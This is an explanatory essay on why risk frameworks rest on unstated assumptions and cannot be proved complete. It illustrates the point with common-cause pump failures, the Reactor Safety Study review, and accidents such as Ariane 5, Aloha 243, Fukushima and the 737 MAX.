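# Unmodelled assumptions in risk analysis: why no safety framework can be proved complete

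## What does a risk framework assume?

A risk framework is a set of methods, thresholds and rules that an organisation uses to identify dangers, judge them and decide what to do. Nuclear regulators use such frameworks to decide whether a reactor may run, banks use them to estimate how large a loss they could survive, and companies that build advanced AI systems use them to decide whether a new model is safe to release. Every verdict depends on conditions, such as a reactor being safe enough if its pumps are as reliable as the tests suggest and no flood rises higher than the wall. The conditions that an analysis takes as true without showing them are its assumptions.

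Analysts write down some of their assumptions and leave out others, often because they did not notice making them. Readers can check the written assumptions, but the conclusion depends just as much on the unwritten ones, which go unchecked. Nuclear engineers have argued about this problem in public since the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

### Three questions and a tree

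Students often first learn to define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, as in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected that this product makes a rare catastrophe look the same as a frequent nuisance. They proposed asking instead what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. They defined risk as the whole table of answers, with one scenario per line, each with its probability and damage. Paté-Cornell (2025) still uses this definition.

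Kaplan and Garrick wrote that the table answers the question provided it "contains all the scenarios we can think of". Risk therefore depends on who is doing the thinking. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox, put there by somebody else. If asked whether it was risky to reach inside for his letters, he would have said of course not. His reasoning was sound, but his list of scenarios did not include a snake.

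Engineers usually fill in the table with the help of an event tree. The analyst starts from one mishap, the initiating event, and follows it forward, splitting the path wherever a safeguard either works or fails. Each complete path is a scenario. Its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the way. (A fault tree runs backwards, from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it.)

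An imaginary plant loses its main cooling water once every ten years. It has two backup pumps, either of which is enough. Each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If both fail, the operators have an hour to restore the main supply, and they fail one time in ten. The probability that both pumps fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The frequency of core damage by this path is therefore 0.1 × 0.000001 × 0.1 per year, or once in 100 million years.

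That is a very comfortable number, and it contains an assumption that appears nowhere in the working. Multiplying the two pump figures is legitimate only if the failure of one pump makes the failure of the other no more likely. Real backup pumps tend to have the same manufacturer and the same maintenance crew, and they may stand in the same room. Suppose that 5% of pump failures have a shared cause which disables both. The probability of losing both is now

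0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 51 times in a million. Followed through the tree, the change looks like this, in expected occurrences per million years of operation:

| Path through the tree | Pumps fail independently | 5% of failures have a shared cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one pump starts | about 100,000 | about 100,000 | Safe shutdown |
| Both pumps fail, operators restore the supply | 0.09 | 4.6 | Damaged equipment |
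| Both pumps fail, operators do not restore it | 0.01 | 0.51 | Damaged core |

Testing the pumps one at a time would not expose the mistake, because each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing whether or not they share a cause of failure. The mistake also exaggerates the benefit of adding a third identical pump. If failures were independent, the third pump would cut the chance of total failure a thousandfold. If it is exposed to the same shared cause, the chance falls only from 51 in a million to 50 in a million.

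If the regulator tolerates core damage from this cause no more than once in ten million years, the plant passes on the first calculation and fails on the second. Independence is then a load-bearing assumption, meaning one whose failure would change the conclusion or the decision. The second calculation also has unwritten assumptions. For example, it treats the operators' chance of success as the same whatever stopped the pumps, though a flood that disabled the pumps might also keep people out of the building. If the operators always fail when the cause is shared, core damage is roughly ten times more frequent than the second calculation gives.

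### What the analyst knows, and what is missing

Flage and Askeland (2020), in *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments*, distinguish explicit assumptions from tacit ones. An explicit assumption might concern the number of people exposed to a hazard or the reliability of a safety system. An analyst who formulates no assumptions can still make a tacit one just by judging how probable something is. That judgement draws on data, information and justified beliefs, which may include an unstated belief about how the system works. The probability is conditional on all of these, so the pump calculation gives the probability of a double failure *given* everything the analyst took for granted, including independence. Stating "we assume that the pumps fail independently" would not change the calculated probability, but it would let readers dispute the assumption.

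The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts the problem differently, by what the analyst is uncertain about. Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) first sets aside randomness, such as whether a pump starts today. (A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment, the kind of analysis that event trees and fault trees make possible.) It then divides the remaining uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, into three types. *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) traces this division to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s.

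Parameter uncertainty concerns the value of an input. For example, the pumps may fail once in 700 demands rather than once in 1,000. Analysts give the input a range of values, with a probability for each, and carry that range through to the result. Model uncertainty arises where experts have no agreed way to represent some part of the plant. Drouin and colleagues give the treatment of shared-cause failures as one example. Analysts usually rerun the analysis under a different assumption to see how much the result changes. Completeness uncertainty comes from dangers or causes missing from the analysis, so analysts have no input to vary and no alternative model to run.

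Drouin and colleagues split this last type again, into omissions the analysts know about and omissions they don't. A plant may have no earthquake analysis, or its owner may have chosen not to model accidents during shutdown. Sometimes nobody has developed a method, as with the effects of ageing equipment or of how an organisation runs. For a known gap, the analysts can extend the model or do a bounding calculation, in which they assume something close to the worst about the missing item and show that the total still barely changes. This works only for an item that somebody can name. The guidance relies on other protections, such as safety margins, for unknown omissions.

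*Risk assessment assumptions* (Beard, 2004) makes much the same distinction between sequences of events that nobody knows about and sequences that people know about but effectively ignore. The distinction matters for blame as well as for method, because somebody decided to leave out the earthquake and can be asked why.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first large test of these ideas began in 1972, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. No commercial reactor core had yet melted, so there were no such accidents to count. Rasmussen proposed instead to calculate and add the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety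 Study*, the study would be the first probabilistic risk assessment of its kind.

The final version, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, appeared in October 1975. The study examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred. According to the accompanying press release, a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident. Hendrie (1979) later quoted the release to Congress as chairman of the NRC.

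Misgivings in Congress led the NRC to appoint a seven-member review group that included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the reviewers argued that event trees and fault trees are just logic and that the NRC should use them more. They were much more critical of how the study team had applied them.

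One of their examples is the two-pump problem in a real reactor. The study team needed the probability that three adjacent control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion times. If 1% of single failures also caused the other two to fail, all three would fail once in a million times. The team had noticed that failures could share a cause, but its two estimates differed by a factor of a million. It took their geometric mean, one in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have been 500 times higher.

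Lewis and colleagues conceded that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing such trees. A real plant has perhaps billions of paths, and the study team had selected a small number. But they thought it superficial to stop at that objection, since nobody claims to have listed everything. They asked whether the team had missed anything significant, meaning anything that would at least double the overall risk.

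The group was divided on this point. In the three years since publication, nobody had found an unlisted sequence that could lead to a major accident. Reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years by then. Some members felt this was long enough for warning signs of such an accident to begin to appear, and none had, with the possible exception of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Others admitted to a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method to such a complex system and be confident that the combined probability of all known and unknown sequences was well below the limit set by experience.

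The clean record was weaker evidence of safety than it may sound. A type of reactor that melts down on average once in 2,000 reactor-years would still have about a six in seven chance of running for 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. Warning signs happen more often than meltdowns, so they are more informative, but only if somebody recognises them.

The reviewers were firmer about shared causes, where they found the arguments for completeness unconvincing. Their reason shows how a careful search can still miss something. The study team had looked for shared causes only within the event trees they had already selected, which were those that ordinary analysis gave an appreciable chance of ending in a melted core. But a shared cause might set off a sequence the team had already discarded because it looked negligible when its failures were treated as independent.

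The reviewers could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, was more favourable. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concludes that the results might understate the risk by less than a factor of four, but most likely overstate it. The NRC sided with the reviewers. In the policy statement that Hendrie sent to Congress in January 1979, the commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the study's method.

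### Two ways to check

The owner of a dangerous system often has to persuade a regulator that it is safe. In many industries the owner does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers verify the system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that the specification is right for the world in which the system will operate. Suppose the specification for a backup pump requires 200 litres a second within thirty seconds of a signal. Engineers can verify this on a test stand. They also need to validate the requirement, because a pump that delivers 200 litres a second on the stand may not keep the reactor core covered in a real accident with weed in the water intake.

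The same two checks apply to a risk framework. An auditor can verify that the analysts worked through every hazard on the official list. Validating that the list includes every hazard that matters is much harder. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had argued that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick granted that the critics had a point about the method, but not that it counted against reactors in particular, since an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They proposed adding a line labelled "other" to the table of scenarios and estimating its probability like that of any other line. This makes the list exhaustive by definition but does not identify the missing scenarios.

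The useful definition of completeness is therefore close to the one the 1978 reviewers used. A framework is complete if it omits nothing that would change the decision, even if it doesn't list every possible scenario. Finding one omitted danger that would change the decision shows that a framework is incomplete. The disputed claim is that no amount of evidence could show that a framework is complete.

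## How have unexamined assumptions led to accidents?

What a risk framework left out often becomes clear only after an accident. In the five cases below, a false assumption got through design, testing and review. The cases also add to a dispute among disaster researchers. Some think certain accidents are impossible to foresee, while others think there are nearly always warnings.

### Ariane 5, 1996

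On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence it swerved, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

The rocket tracked its movements with an inertial reference system, a unit with its own small computer. Part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch crew could quickly restart a countdown that stopped in its last moments. Crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

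The alignment software calculated a number related to horizontal speed and converted it to a format with a maximum of 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path, the number could not get that high in the time available. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number exceeded the maximum, and the unit running the software shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed an error code from the failed unit as if it were flight data, and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

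The engineers had nearly caught this problem. They found seven numbers that might overflow but protected only four, to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three, including the one that later overflowed, were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Several project partners agreed, but the Inquiry Board found no justification for the decision in the code, and thought that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

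The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. A ground test with simulated signals was feasible and would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its full-flight simulations but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because the units were already considered qualified.

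The designers also assumed that one unit would survive whatever stopped the other. This is an extreme form of the two-pump mistake, because when both units run the same software on nearly the same data, almost every software failure has a shared cause. The Inquiry Board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of preparing only for random hardware failures.

### Aloha Airlines 243, 1988

On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 levelled off at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands and lost an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage. The rush of air swept a flight attendant overboard to her death, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots landed the plane on Maui.

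Boeing had designed the plane to survive torn skin. Metal strips called tear straps divided the fuselage into small panels. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to change direction, so that the skin would flap open and release the pressure safely. *Boeing 737-200*, a later summary of the accident by the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists this expectation as one of two flawed assumptions. The other was that the airlines' inspections would be effective. The first assumption made the second more dangerous, because an inspection programme for older aircraft left out the fuselage skin on the grounds that anyone would notice an open flap.

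Glue and rivets held the skin's overlapping sheets together. The glue was supposed to carry the load, but it often bonded badly. Moisture got in, corrosion forced the sheets apart, and the load passed to the rivets. Small cracks grew from neighbouring rivet holes, then joined rather suddenly into one crack too long for the straps to stop.

*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes how Boeing had tested for both tears and fatigue. Its engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage to imitate a broken engine blade, and the skin flapped open as intended. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its planned life, and found no major cracks. The Aloha plane had made only 89,680 flights, but it was 19 years old, badly bonded and flew in salty air, while the test fuselage was new, properly bonded and dry.

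Aloha scheduled its maintenance by flight-hours, but fuselage fatigue depends mostly on the number of flights, because each flight pressurises the cabin once. The airline overhauled its planes every 15,000 flight-hours, which looked stricter than the 20,000 that Boeing recommended. However, the accident plane's flights had averaged 24 minutes, and Aloha's planes were making about twice as many flights per hour in the air as Boeing had assumed. Aloha's 15,000 hours therefore included about as many flights as Boeing would have expected in 30,000.

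Airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970, and Boeing abandoned the design in 1972. In 1981 another 737 broke up over Taiwan because of corrosion in its lower fuselage. By 1987 airlines had found fatigue cracks in four of the joints, and Boeing issued an alert recommending that airlines inspect all of them. The FAA required inspections only for the pair it thought most likely to crack, partly because of the amount of work involved. The Aloha fuselage failed at a joint that was in Boeing's alert but not in the FAA's order.

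The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded in *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* that the probable cause was the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the damage. Downer puts more weight on the failure of the tear straps. The difference in emphasis matters because a missed inspection is much easier to foresee than a new way for metal to crack.

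### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011, and the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

In March 2011 a tsunami overwhelmed the flood defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out the power for its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and this one was more than twice as high.

Downer (2019) points out in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* that the defences at Fukushima performed as designed. The plant's designers had relied on the best seismology available at the time, and had underestimated how large an earthquake could occur off the coast. The regulator's models were built on the same assumption, so they could not expose the mistake. By 2008, however, TEPCO's own engineers had used a newer government earthquake assessment to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Management asked for further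 study and had built no new defences when the tsunami struck.

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. Both planes were less than four months old (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*). The 737 MAX had a new automatic system that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing up too steeply. The system used one such sensor at a time, although the plane carried two. Boeing assumed that if the system misfired, the pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within about four seconds. On both flights, a false sensor reading set the system off repeatedly while the pilots were also dealing with other alarms.

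Boeing had evidence against its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The first 737 MAX crash was even stronger evidence. Boeing and the FAA responded by reminding pilots of the correct procedure and let the planes keep flying, so the fleet's safety still depended on pilots' reactions, which had failed to prevent the first crash.

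### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was 15 megatons, but planners had expected 6 according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), or 6 to 7 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached inhabited islands within hours. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, it was the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians.

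The usual explanation is that the bomb's designers made a false assumption. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert, not realising that fast neutrons could produce tritium from it too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) presents this as a dramatic example of model failure and attributes most of the explosion's energy to the neglected lithium-7.

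The explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick, of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). Their group recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes and found that the lithium-7 reactions added little to the yield. At the group's request, colleagues at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, checked independently and got similar results.

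The designers had handled lithium-7 crudely. A paper published on the day of the test put its tritium production from one of the possible reactions at about a seventh of the modern value. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate close to today's, mostly from measurements that already existed, so the designers could have corrected their false belief before the test. But the result of their calculations did not depend on it. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the real error lay elsewhere in the calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and they think nobody may ever fully understand it.

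The first false assumption found after an accident may not have caused it. Rerunning the events can show whether that assumption produces the failure. The Ariane investigators did this with the real trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events. The lithium story failed the same kind of check after circulating for decades, even in internal Los Alamos documents.

### Four ways for an assumption to fail

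An assumption may have gone unstated, been wrong from the start, become false later, or been doubted by people who didn't act on their doubt. Most of these accidents involved more than one bad assumption, so it makes more sense to classify the assumptions than the accidents.

| Assumption | How it failed | A clear chance to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5: the backup unit will survive whatever stops the first | Apparently never stated | When engineers specified that any such error should shut the unit down |
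| Ariane 5: the horizontal-speed number will stay small | True for Ariane 4, false for Ariane 5 | A ground test with Ariane 5's trajectory |
| Aloha 243: tear straps will stop a crack | Wrong from the start | A fatigue test on a badly bonded, corroded fuselage |
| Fukushima: no tsunami will exceed the design height | Wrong from the start, later doubted but not acted on | TEPCO's estimate in 2008 |
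| 737 MAX: pilots will respond within four seconds | Wrong from the start, later doubted but not acted on | The simulator session in 2012 |
| Castle Bravo: the yield calculation is roughly right | Wrong from the start, for unknown reasons | Unknown |

The categories overlap, because the first concerns what people wrote down, the next two concern the world, and the last concerns what people did with their doubts. Separating them is still useful because they call for different remedies. An assumption that was once true is hard to deal with because the old evidence for it is good. Ariane 4's successful flights did show that the software worked on Ariane 4. When people already doubt an assumption, more analysis may not help much. TEPCO had a tsunami estimate in 2008 but did not decide to build defences based on it.

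### Could anyone have known?

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias affects accident investigators as much as anyone, since they know which few documents to pull out of the thousands on file.

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters in the 1970s. According to Downer, Turner found that unheeded warnings had always preceded them, and he called disasters "failures of foresight". Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, likewise writes in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015) that there are always warning signs before a major accident. She reports that investigators commonly find that somebody had identified the hazard but dismissed it as too unlikely.

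John Downer, a sociologist of technology, defines an epistemic accident as one that happens because a technological assumption proves false, even though it was reasonable to hold beforehand. He argues that a test can't reproduce the whole world, so engineers have to judge which conditions matter, using the same theories that they used for the design. If a theory is wrong, the test may contain the same error, and the design passes. Boeing, for example, tested the fuselage with blades because it expected broken engine blades to cause the worst tears. Before the accident, nothing distinguished this false belief from the many true ones. Engineers have to act on beliefs that might be false, so Downer concludes that some such accidents will happen however well people run their organisations.

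Downer's argument is persuasive about engineering in general but much weaker about any particular accident. If some of an engineer's beliefs are false and nobody knows which, surprises are likely, but it doesn't follow that nobody could have prevented a given accident. Downer doesn't claim that many accidents are epistemic, and he says his argument would stand even if Aloha turned out not to be an example. But an argument that doesn't depend on its examples can't show how common epistemic accidents are.

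Downer suggests how epistemic accidents differ from what the sociologist Charles Perrow calls normal accidents, in which several trivial faults combine. A particular combination of faults is unlikely to recur, whereas an epistemic accident should recur until somebody corrects the false belief behind it. Epistemic accidents should also be more likely in novel designs. The Comet, an early British jet airliner that broke up in flight three times in 1953 and 1954, fits this pattern well. But recurrence is a poor test for epistemic accidents, because any uncorrected design fault can cause repeated accidents. The 737 MAX also crashed twice, and Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, attributes those crashes to "avoidable design shortcomings".

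A fair way to compare the two views is to count a warning only if somebody recorded it before the accident and it pointed to something useful people could have done. This excludes the crack that a passenger noticed in the fuselage while boarding the Aloha flight and didn't mention to the crew. She had no particular reason to think she knew more about the plane than the people flying it, though her silence looks like a glaring omission now.

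The 737 MAX easily passes this test, and so does Fukushima after 2008. Fukushima does not pass it at the time of its design, at least on the seismology. Downer calls it an epistemic accident "at least in part", but concedes in a footnote that the claim is weaker if operators are expected to rebuild their plants as the science changes. An assumption that was a reasonable mistake when a plant was designed can therefore become negligent while the plant is running.

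Aloha is harder to classify. The FAA says that the history of corrosion and cracking was widely known but that people had not fully understood its implications, which supports Downer. Yet following Boeing's advice to inspect all the joints did not require understanding how the cracks would join up. Those inspections might not have saved the plane, however. At one of the joints where inspection was compulsory, investigators found cracks that the required test should have detected. They could not establish whether Aloha's staff had done the test badly or skipped it.

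The Ariane 5 failure doesn't fully support either side. The fault could have been found beforehand, since the trajectory data existed and a feasible test would have revealed it. But it is hard to find a warning sign, because the software had never failed in this way on Ariane 4 and nobody made the comparison that would have shown the assumption was wrong. The change of rocket could count as a warning, and Leveson stresses that accidents often follow changes. But almost every engineering project changes something, so if any change counts, the claim that warnings always exist is true but not very informative.

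Castle Bravo can't support either side while its cause is unknown. That leaves three accidents out of five with a recorded warning, even if it came late. These cases can't show how often warnings occur in general, because they are famous and most had long investigations. Nobody searches as hard through the files of planes that landed safely. If those files contain just as many worried memos, a worried memo is little help in predicting which plane will crash. Leveson partly accepts this point, since she grants that some signs may be recognisable only in hindsight. She and Downer then disagree mostly about whether a sign that nobody could have recognised at the time should count as a warning.

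Downer also treats unforeseeable accidents as unavoidable, but often they aren't. Leveson suggests that Fukushima's designers could have arranged the plant so that a breach of the sea wall would not cut off all its power, which would not have required better seismology. The Inquiry Board made a similar point about Ariane, where the guidance units could have kept sending their best estimates after the error. Precautions like these limit the damage whichever assumption turns out to be false.

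Downer could fairly reply that the tear straps were exactly this sort of precaution. Boeing installed them so that the plane would survive a tear whatever its cause, and they failed because of a false belief about how tears behave. More layers of protection should make accidents rarer, but they can't guarantee that none will happen, because each layer has assumptions of its own.

If that's right, unforeseeable accidents should make up a growing share of the total as an industry gets better at preventing the ordinary ones. Downer thinks this has already happened with airliners. He writes that in the rare cases where a failure is the manufacturer's fault, the cause has almost always been hidden in the uncertainties of its tests and models. This is why he was so alarmed when a 737 MAX lost a panel in flight in 2024, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts.

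The dispute also matters for blame. Downer admits that companies could call an accident epistemic to escape responsibility, and he offers no simple rule for telling when they are right. Knowing when a decision was made helps, though. The people who chose Fukushima's original tsunami height can fairly say that they used the best science they had, but TEPCO's managers could not say that after 2008.

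## Why can no framework prove that it is complete?

Fukushima's designers could have worked harder on their list of dangers, but no amount of work would have proved that the list was complete. The argument for this is fairly short:

1. A framework's verdict holds only if its assumptions hold.
2. Checking an assumption takes evidence, and evidence supports an assumption only with the help of further assumptions.
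3. Dangerous systems are open systems, meaning that things outside their description can affect them. Nobody has a master list of those things, so nobody can check the list of assumptions against one.
4. One missed danger that would change the decision shows that a framework is incomplete. Successful checks don't show that it is complete, because an incomplete framework can pass them too.
5. Evidence can therefore refute a framework's completeness but cannot prove it.

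The pump calculation illustrates the first step, since its reassuring figure held only if the pumps failed independently. The rest of the argument needs more defence, most of which comes from philosophers who were thinking about science in general, not accidents.

### Checks need assumptions too

Suppose engineers start a backup pump 1,000 times and it fails once. This supports the assumed failure rate only if the test signal resembles the signal in a real emergency, the instruments read correctly, and the repeated testing hasn't left the pump in better condition than usual. The engineers can check each of these conditions, but each check depends on further conditions. In practice they stop when they reach beliefs that nobody involved doubts, which is usually a sensible judgement but not a proof.

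Any risk analysis that uses past data assumes that the future will resemble the past, and no amount of past data can prove this. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why past experience should tell us anything about the future. Bread has nourished people so far, but there is no contradiction in supposing that tomorrow's loaf won't. Arguing that nature will stay regular because it always has been is circular, since the argument already assumes that the future will resemble the past. An analyst who applies a failure rate from past pumps to future ones relies on the same assumption.

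Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in the early twentieth century that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other beliefs to derive a prediction from it, such as beliefs about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the other beliefs is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers call the result the Duhem–Quine thesis.

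The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They worked out where an eighth would have to be, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and the fault was in Newton's theory. The assumption of seven planets was a claim of completeness, and it failed as such claims usually do, when somebody found another item. But astronomers could not tell from the odd orbit alone whether they had missed a planet or had the wrong theory of gravity.

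A passed test can also mislead. *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* (Wortman and Kee, 2022) describes how staff at the South Texas Project nuclear plant checked the control rods after refuelling. They dropped the rods and timed the fall from release until the rods began to brake. The rods passed, but when the reactor shut down from full power in December 1995, three of its 57 rods stopped up to three inches short of the bottom. All three were in fuel assemblies of a new design, and investigators concluded that irradiated assemblies were becoming prone to buckling. The plant's safety margin was large enough to cover the shortfall. The staff had measured the fall correctly, but in relying on the test they assumed that a rod that starts braking on time will also go all the way in.

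### There is no master list

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) gave the best-known statement of the problem with open systems, in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They were worried about computer models that officials used to justify decisions, such as where to bury nuclear waste. They use "verify" to mean showing that something is true, which is stricter than the engineer's sense of checking a machine against its specification.

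In their example, a person says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the person goes out. The statement looks false until we learn that the person's mother has died. It was an honest statement of intent that left out what would happen in an emergency. The speaker could add "unless somebody in my family dies", but the statement would still leave out other emergencies, such as a house fire.

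Oreskes and colleagues argue that models of nature have the same gap. Modellers never have complete data, so they fill in the rest with assumptions, and nobody can establish in advance how well those assumptions will hold at a new site. A good match with observations doesn't prove a model correct, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel out. They cite a review of five studies that compared earlier models' predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. Such models typically fail because the modellers misunderstood the system or did not foresee a change in it. Five is a small number, and a poor forecast doesn't always mean that somebody left something out, but these cases show that a good fit to past data doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

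An analyst would do well to check a list of dangers against a longer one, perhaps compiled from accident records or by a panel of experts, but this cannot prove that the list is complete. Accident records contain only what has already happened, and experts can list only what they think of, so the longer list may also be incomplete.

Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of. This is reliable only if the true theory is among those they considered, and the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that it repeatedly wasn't. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Safety arguments often have the same form, in which analysts rule out each known danger and conclude that the system is safe.

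One of his examples, in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every cell in the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive cells and direct the growth of the offspring. This explained why children resemble their parents and even why some animals can regrow limbs. In this theory, the parent's body causes the child's features. Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material, which is roughly what biologists believe now. He missed this possibility even when Francis Galton presented a theory of that kind.

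Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, reply that Darwin may have been convinced but other biologists weren't. The critic George Henry Lewes granted in 1868 that the theory connected many facts, but objected that nobody had independent evidence that the particles existed. Novick and Scholl think that biologists have generally insisted on such evidence, and that this protects them from much of the problem. Votsis objects that Stanford's three main cases, all theories of heredity, are too few to support a conclusion about the history of science.

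These replies defend biology well, but they help risk analysts much less. Independent evidence can show that a proposed cause exists and can produce the effect. To show that a list of dangers is complete, however, an analyst needs evidence that no other cause exists, and even excellent evidence about each danger on the list provides very little of that.

A clean safety record doesn't prove that a framework is complete. If a framework is complete, no unlisted danger will cause an accident, but an incomplete framework can also go without such accidents. Inferring completeness from their absence is the mistake logicians call affirming the consequent.

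Refuting completeness is easier than proving it, because people need to be right about only one danger, not about everything they had not thought of. Somebody still has to find the missing danger and show that it would have changed the decision. At Castle Bravo, the crude treatment of lithium-7 looked like a disastrous mistake for decades, but it had made little difference. A refutation also relies on assumptions, so Duhem's point applies here too.

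### The line labelled "other"

A catch-all is a category for everything not listed, and sometimes the truth falls into it. The "other" line in a table of scenarios is one example, and doctors use another when they allow for "some unknown disease".

In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists argued over whether light consisted of particles or waves. Duhem asked about this dispute, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, describes a puzzle that neither theory could explain. Some gases block light of one precise wavelength while letting through light of almost the same wavelength, which leaves dark lines in the spectrum. With hindsight, Salmon writes, the catch-all (the hypothesis that neither theory was right) was looking very strong, because the explanation had to wait for atomic physics. A physicist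 who rejected both theories in 1840 would have been right without knowing anything about atoms.

The "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed has the same weakness. They hoped to estimate its probability with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability from evidence, using the fact that no scenario in the category has happened yet.

Suppose two analysts agree that unlisted accidents happen either once in 1,000 reactor-years or once in a million. The pessimist thinks the two rates are equally likely, and the optimist gives the higher rate a 1% chance. Then 500 reactor-years pass without an unlisted accident. The probability of this is about 61% at the higher rate and almost 100% at the lower one, so by Bayes' theorem both analysts should multiply their odds on the higher rate by about 0.61.

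| | Chance of the higher rate, before | Chance of the higher rate, after | Average expected frequency, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 50% | 38% | once in 2,600 reactor-years |
| Optimist | 1% | 0.6% | once in 141,000 reactor-years |

The optimist and the pessimist still disagree by a factor of more than 50, almost entirely because their starting estimates were different. It would take about 4,600 clean reactor-years to bring the pessimist's estimate down to the optimist's starting point. Bayes' theorem is valid here, but there is too little evidence to bring the two estimates together.

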